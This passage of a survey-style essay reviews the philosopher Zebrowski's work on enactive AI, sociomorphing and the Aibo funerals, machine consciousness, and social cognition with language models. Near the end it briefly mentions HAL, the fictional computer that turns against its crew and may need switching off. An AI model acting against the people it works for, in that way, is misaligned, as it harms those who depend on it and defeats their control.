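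Zebrowski returned to the idea in October 2025 in a talk at a centennial celebration of Dewey's *Experience and Nature*. Beloit College lists the talk as "Machines of Action-Undergoing: Deweyan Habits for Enactive AI." Dewey held that experience involves doing something and undergoing what follows. On that view, to have experience, a robot would need to be changed by the results of its actions, not just repeat the actions.

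### Sociomorphing and the Aibo funerals

Participatory sense-making has a second problem with robots. It tends to assume that both participants are social in roughly the same way, and a person and a robot are not. People usually describe such encounters as anthropomorphism, the subject of Zebrowski's "Fear of a Bot Planet," and so as a mistake or a game of make-believe. Johanna Seibt, Christina Vestergaard and Malene Damholdt proposed "sociomorphing" in 2020 because they thought this left something out. People undress in front of a dog without embarrassment, for example. They treat the dog as company, but they don't treat it as a person. Seibt and her colleagues give sociomorphing five marks, which Zebrowski and McGraw adopt:

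1. It is direct perception.
2. What someone perceives are non-human capacities, which may resemble human social capacities closely or hardly at all.
3. It arises in practical dealings with the other, or in watching such dealings, and guides how people make sense of them.
4. It usually happens before conscious thought, but it can be conscious.
5. The capacities are actual features of the other, judged from the standpoint of an outside observer.

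Zebrowski and McGraw's main example is Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In 2015 the *New York Times* reported that families in Japan were holding funerals for Aibos that could no longer be repaired. Aibo adapted to the way its owners trained it, so each family's robot came to behave differently. One owner compared its arrival to having a new baby, "because we had to raise it." Zebrowski and McGraw think the owners were responding to capacities Aibo really had, while knowing very well that it was neither a pet nor a child.

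This is a plausible reading of the owner's remark, since Aibo did change with its upbringing, but the funerals are poor evidence for it. An owner who anthropomorphized Aibo in the ordinary way, believing it had loved the family, would also hold a funeral. Japanese temples also hold memorial services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles, which have no social capacities for anyone to perceive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask owners what they thought Aibo could do and compare the answers with how it worked.

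The fifth mark requires this comparison, and one encounter may involve both perception and projection. The sociologist Sherry Turkle was embarrassed to find that it made her happy when Cog, Brooks's humanoid robot, turned its head to follow her. She competed with another visitor for its attention. She was right to perceive that Cog was tracking her, but her rivalry was partly a projection because Cog could not prefer her to the other visitor.

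Sociomorphing is a useful correction to the idea that people must be fooled whenever they treat a robot socially, but it helps less with the problem of autonomy. Zebrowski and McGraw hope that it will allow for degrees of autonomy, and suggest Boston Dynamics' dog-like robots as an interesting candidate. But the concept is a way to classify social capacities and how people experience them. A robot might have many of these capacities, such as following a gaze or learning a routine, without any self-sustaining processes. The Boston Dynamics robots move around without supervision, which is autonomy in the engineers' sense.

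Zebrowski and McGraw propose a framework but report no experiments. They say that targeted experiments are the next step, and Seibt's group has already developed an instrument for studying how people perceive robots. Reed's crank experiment and Auvray's line experiment could also be adapted. Researchers could replace one partner with a program that adapts, then with one that has self-sustaining habits, and see whether people divide the work or take turns with either. If both programs did as well as a human partner, enactive autonomy would seem to add nothing to the interaction itself, and its defenders would have to say what else it explains.

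Zebrowski and McGraw developed sociomorphing further in "Getting Comfortable with Robots," a panel with John Sullins, Antonio Chella and Shannon Vallor published in 2025. According to PhilPeople, the panel discussed it alongside "artificial phronesis," a machine counterpart of practical wisdom, and robots' inner speech, which people could listen to for a more accurate understanding of a robot. Inner speech might help people perceive a robot's actual capacities, as long as the words reflect the processes that control its behavior. If the robot merely produced a plausible commentary, people would more easily project onto it capacities it lacks.

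## Intelligence, consciousness and language models

Zebrowski's longest work on whether machines can think is *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a book she wrote with Eric Dietrich, Chris Fields, John Sullins and Bram Van Heuveln. It sorts the disputes of 1950 to 2000 into four "AI wars" between philosophers and the people building AI, and then discusses consciousness and ethics.

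### The AI wars

The first war was about whether AI is possible. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that it isn't, using Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has some true statement it can't prove. A mathematician can see that the statement is true, Lucas said, so the mathematician's mind is not such a system. The usual reply is that the mathematician would have to know the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about anything as complicated as a human mind. Zebrowski and her co-authors criticized Lucas's argument at length in a 2022 article.

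The second war was about design, specifically whether an intelligent machine should follow explicit rules or learn in a network of simple units loosely modeled on neurons. The third was about meaning. In the best-known argument, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that a computer running a program understands no more than he does. The fourth was about relevance. When a robot moves a cup, the coffee moves too, but the color of the cup stays the same. People know at once which facts to reconsider, but programmers struggled to give a machine this ability without making it check every fact.

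In *Great Philosophical Objections to AI*, Sullins (2020) wrote in an abstract that "the AI Wars are mostly quiet now." The book tries to explain why, without declaring a winner. One of its suggestions is that the history of AI looks like a search for the right algorithm, although nobody had scientific grounds to expect that one exists. AI researchers had no criterion for what would count as finding a mind, whereas physicists looking for the Higgs boson knew in advance what would count as finding it.

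The second edition of *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence*, by Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, came out on 8 January 2026. According to the table of contents on Perlego, it has a new third part on how generative models "reignite old controversies," with chapters on meaning in language models, whether these models have changed the debate about consciousness, and sustainability.

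### Colleagues instead of copies

Between the two editions, the same five people asked whether anyone should want to build a human-like mind. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024), they reject four reasons for trying: to have company in the universe, to meet a challenge, to learn how our own minds work, and to get work done.

Dietrich and colleagues' moral argument is that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer. To be intelligent in the way people are, it would have to register when things go wrong, and if it could imagine the future, it would also register troubles that hadn't happened yet. An engineer who built such a machine for the challenge would put the risk on the machine, unlike someone climbing Everest, who takes the risk herself. A machine built for company might end up as an exhibit or a pet, and one built for labor would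 be a slave. They reject any claim made before the evidence is in that AIs must be conscious or can't be, and they think the possibility of consciousness is enough to make building such a machine wrong.

They reject the scientific reason on other grounds, arguing that nobody can build a human mind without first having a theory of how it works. People made fires long before they knew any chemistry, but nobody will build a human mind by luck and then study it to learn how it works. They make an exception for developmental robotics, in which engineers build robots to test accounts of learning that psychologists have already worked out with children and animals.

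They also doubt that "human intelligence" is a definite target. People differ widely in memory, mental imagery and empathy, and someone brilliant at science may be poor at making decisions. An average of everyone might describe nobody, and a combination of everyone's best abilities might not be coherent. This applies Zebrowski's argument about the standard body to minds. Human intelligence is also not fully general, since people have long recognized the problem of living together peacefully but have not solved it.

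Dietrich and colleagues propose that AI should aim to improve combinations of a human intelligence with some "other intelligence," which can range from something as simple as Otto's notebook to a human colleague. On this view, engineers do best when they build machines for necessary tasks that people do badly, such as autopilots, which are useful because they don't get bored.

They distinguish two ways of working with a machine. In the first, a biologist gives a protein sequence to AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, and comes back for the answer. That works when the biologist can specify the goal fully in advance. For open-ended problems, people and machines may have to settle on intermediate goals together, as colleagues do. A machine that could do this would be a "team player." It would know when to ask for help and whom to ask, be able to explain what it was doing, and care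 about its partners' goals as well as its own.

It would also need some grasp of its partners' *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism encounters it. AlphaFold works with correlations between strings of data, without understanding what a protein is. Dietrich and colleagues hold that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, likewise worked with correlations between words and phrases. They think people who credited it with insight into the human world had confused its *Umwelt* with their own.

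The proposal's weak point is the word "care." If a machine that registers stress can suffer, then a machine colleague that cares about its goals can probably suffer when it fails to reach them. Dietrich and colleagues partly see this, since they find it ethically troublesome that people could always cut a machine colleague's power. But they don't show that a machine could care without being able to suffer, and unless it could, their moral objection to copying human minds seems to apply to building team players too.

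They also underestimated how soon AI could help people overcome their resistance to evidence, writing that an AI adviser able to do this was far beyond current systems. Their article had been online for a month when Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

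### Intelligence and consciousness

Zebrowski's January 2024 essay on the Blog of the APA is blunter than the joint article. She thinks that people use "AI" for so many things that they no longer know what they are arguing about, and she wants to separate intelligence from consciousness. Machines, in her view, are already intelligent. A calculator, she writes, is far more mathematically intelligent than any living person, and also "profoundly dull." She considers consciousness the only reason AI is still interesting, and suggests that researchers who want to understand the mind should leave the label "AI" to clever algorithms and call their own subject machine consciousness.

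Zebrowski blames cognitive science for the confusion. William James defined psychology as the study of states of consciousness, but later researchers learned to study thinking without mentioning experience. She compares the field to her dog, which gets as close as it can when she is holding chocolate and then refuses to look. Without a theory connecting thought to experience, the public had little basis for judging Google engineer Blake Lemoine's 2022 claim that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

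Zebrowski also has a moral reason for not calling present systems minds. She describes most of them as biased "probability machines" that specialize in plagiarism. If people treated them as minds, she argues, they would blame the systems for harm to minorities instead of the companies that built them and the lawmakers who failed to regulate them. This is a good reason to be careful about language, but it isn't evidence about whether the systems are conscious. People could also treat a system as a mind and still blame the company that built it, just as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

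The essay is in tension with the joint article in two places. In the essay, Zebrowski defends machine consciousness as a "mad science" that will teach people what they are, which is close to the scientific reason the five co-authors had rejected. She could answer that she has the developmental roboticists' approach in mind, in which researchers start with a theory and use the machine to test it. The essay is harder to reconcile with the article's moral argument, because a successful experiment in machine consciousness might produce something that suffers. Her emphasis on asking whether, how and why conscious machines are possible allows for research that doesn't try to build one.

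The other difficulty is her confidence that "we are nowhere near making conscious machines," a claim she wants philosophers to repeat loudly and often. But she also says that nobody is near a theory of consciousness that would make sense of an artificial version. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, starts from the same lack of a theory but concludes that a firm "no" is as unjustified as a firm "yes." He expects engineers soon to build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, and he thinks nobody will be able to say which theories are right.

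Schwitzgebel has the stronger argument as long as Zebrowski relies only on the lack of a theory. She can be more confident if she relies on enactivism, because a language model has no body to maintain and nothing at stake. The title of her July 2025 talk in Barcelona, "Emotion-As-Value: Enactive Challenges for Machine Consciousness," suggests this approach. But then she can be no more confident in her conclusion than she is in enactivism, which is one of the contested theories Schwitzgebel lists as reasons for doubt. The joint article, which warns of possible AI consciousness "either now or at some time in the future," is closer to his position than her own essay is.

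### ChatGPT and Watson

In the same essay, Zebrowski compared the excitement about ChatGPT with the excitement about Watson, the IBM system that beat Ken Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. At the time, the media were sure that AI would change every business and the way schools teach. IBM went on to sell Watson as an adviser to cancer doctors, but the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas shelved its project after spending about $62 million, and IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022. Many philosophers of AI had predicted the disappointment, she wrote, "just as many of us are unimpressed with ChatGPT." Readers would naturally take this as a forecast that ChatGPT would also disappoint, though she did not say so outright.

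The forecast was wrong. By late 2026, AI systems had solved long-open mathematical problems, and nothing comparable had followed Watson's victory. IBM built Watson to answer quiz questions and had to adapt it laboriously for each new client, whereas developers found that the same language model could write code, translate and work on proofs. Zebrowski compared the publicity, which was similar, but missed this difference in the technology. The mathematical results do not confirm the media's predictions about every business and every classroom, since a machine can prove a theorem without changing how anyone runs a school.

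These results don't refute her claims about consciousness. A proof is correct whether or not a conscious being produced it, and software that no one supposes is conscious can check it line by line. Zebrowski had also granted that machines are very intelligent. But her calculator is now a poor example, because it carries out a procedure that someone else worked out, while a system that settles an open conjecture has to find the steps itself. If that kind of intelligence is also possible without consciousness, her distinction between the two applies beyond arithmetic to much more of what people value in their own thinking.

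The results do weaken one argument in the joint article. Dietrich and colleagues cited GPT-3's "easily revealed lack of semantic knowledge," meaning the silly mistakes it made when questioned, as evidence that it had learned only how words go together. Later models make far fewer such mistakes, so denying that they understand language requires an argument that doesn't depend on errors. The point about *Umwelten* is one, because it concerns what the words are connected to.

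Cognitive scientists also disagree about whether these systems reveal anything about people. Dietrich and colleagues say that current deep learning systems can't be expected to, because "emulation is not explanation." In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. They say that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" (a token is a word or a piece of one) need a better justification. Both sides may be partly right. A model can predict what people will say without working as they do, but psychologists can run experiments on it that they could never run on a person.

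### Social cognition with language models

Zebrowski's 2025 chapter, "How Not to Collaborate with Large Language Models," argues for what its subtitle calls the "current impossibility" of social cognition with AI systems. Her earlier work with Eli McGraw provides one way to reach that conclusion, since participatory sense-making requires two autonomous agents. A language model responds to what someone says, which makes it a better partner than the motor in Reed's crank experiment, but it isn't autonomous in the enactivists' sense. If the user leaves mid-conversation, nothing in the model begins to break down, and the model has no need to repair the relationship.

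She also says in her APA essay that language models only appear to use language as people do, and refers readers to *Linguistic Bodies*, a 2018 book by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Clare Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann make a closely related argument in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They treat language as something people do with their bodies and with each other, at some risk, and conclude that language models "in their present form" cannot be linguistic agents as humans are. Their main example is "algospeak," the coded vocabulary people use on heavily moderated platforms. Someone who writes "unalive" instead of "suicide" is trying to reach other people without losing the post or the account, and has to find a new word once moderators recognize the old one.

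Algospeak shows that people adapt their language when they are under pressure and have something to lose. It is less clear that having something to lose is part of using language, rather than a reason to use it in a certain way. A language model can learn the word "unalive" and use it appropriately. To argue that the model still isn't speaking, Birhane and McGann need the strong claim that risk is part of what makes something language. There is a similar dispute over whether interaction is part of social understanding or only helps bring it about.

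The word "current" in Zebrowski's title, like "in their present form," limits the claim to existing systems. She and McGraw had already suggested that a machine might become autonomous by developing self-sustaining habits. A robot with such habits might count as autonomous, while a larger language model built like today's presumably would not, regardless of how well either conversed.

The chapter is therefore compatible with the 2024 proposal for AI colleagues. Dietrich and colleagues say that machines lack most of what a team player needs, or have it only in rudimentary form, so Zebrowski can want AI colleagues and still deny that anyone has one. The proposal also includes a weaker kind of partnership, in which even a person with a notebook counts as a composite intelligence. A mathematician and a language model can form a productive composite in this sense even without social cognition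 between them. Zebrowski's chapter can't rule out this kind of work, and the mathematical results suggest that it is valuable.

In her 2024 talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, the philosopher Anna Strasser drew on work with Schwitzgebel to argue that exchanges with language models are "quasi-social," somewhere between using a tool and dealing with a person. She points out that adults do things together with small children, who can't form the elaborate shared intentions that philosophers usually require, so partners in a joint action need not have equal abilities. On her account, each needs only some minimal form of agency and enough coordination to anticipate the other. In the most minimal case, only the human feels any commitment.

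That last concession seems too generous. A child who lets an adult down can learn to feel bad about it, but a person committed to a partner that can never reciprocate is in much the same position as someone devoted to a doll. Still, Strasser's approach has an advantage over Zebrowski's because it allows for degrees, which Zebrowski and McGraw hoped to get from sociomorphing. Strasser isn't an enthusiast either, and told her audience that she doesn't want to have conversations with language models. Miroshnychenko offers another intermediate category, the "semi-participant," which reproduces established ways of speaking but doesn't help form the norms behind them.

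Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, uses the same 4E framework as Zebrowski but views the technology much more favourably. He describes AI as a medium through which people extend their own actions, and thinks that language models help to constitute human agency. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Noller is concerned with how AI affects the person's agency, while Zebrowski asks whether there is a second agent in the conversation. Someone could accept both, and hold that a language model extends a person's thinking but is not a second agent.

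In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on language models, Durt and Krämer write that most of the contributors agree that the models lack human understanding, but also that an exchange can be meaningful when one side understands nothing. An enactivist can accept this if "meaningful" means that the human finds meaning in the replies. In participatory sense-making, however, the meaning has to come from both sides.

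The philosopher Carlos Montemayor argues that the best way to align machines with human values is to give them ways of paying attention that serve needs similar to ours. Zebrowski replied in "Shared Ontologies: 4E Cognition and Montemayor's Humanitarian AI" (2024). An enactivist would naturally ask Montemayor how a machine could need anything at all.

### Public remarks on generative AI

Zebrowski took her argument about shared meaning to wider audiences in a talk called "Hell is Other Robots," after Jean-Paul Sartre's line "Hell is other people." She first gave it at a conference in the Netherlands in July 2025 and repeated it in the United States in April 2026. Marquette University's announcement, *Hell is Other Robots* (2026), mentions generative AI in dating apps and hospital rooms, and presents the issue as whether these tools can substitute for humans in intimate and professional relationships.

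She was harsher four days later in a lecture near Washington, D.C. According to Marymount University's *Promise and risk of artificial intelligence tackled at Marymount’s 2026 Bisson Lecture* (2026), she listed "15 dimensions of ethical harm," including environmental damage, political disinformation, surveillance and psychological harm. She called generative AI "basically a nightmare from my perspective," said that no benefits outweigh the harms, and added that most of these systems "should be regulated nearly out of existence." She exempted older AI, including traditional machine learning, which she said has great scientific uses. Carl Sachs, a philosopher at Marymount, described her approach as reasonably moderate.

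Her judgment about harms and benefits doesn't follow from her views on consciousness or meaning, since a tool with no mind can still do more good than harm. The harms and benefits have to be compared directly, and that comparison has changed since April 2026. Her division between generative AI and scientifically useful AI is difficult to maintain now that generative models have produced important mathematics. She could still argue that a few major proofs don't make up for harm to millions of users, or that laboratories could produce such proofs without releasing chatbots to the public.

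Beloit College's list of her press and outreach work also includes a May 2024 article in *The Walrus*, "AI is a False God," and a January 2025 piece in the *Detroit Free Press* about people using AI for "stupid and unnecessary reasons." In 2023 she spoke on Wisconsin radio about whether ethical AI is possible and, later that year, about a lawsuit by authors against OpenAI.

Her other 2025 chapter, "I'm Afraid HAL Can't Do That," is about smart homes. HAL is the computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to the subtitle, a smart home is not "that kind" of existential threat. This leaves open other kinds of threat, so it isn't a judgment on the risks of AI in general. The joint article on AI colleagues also uses HAL as its example of a machine that people may have to switch off as a last resort.
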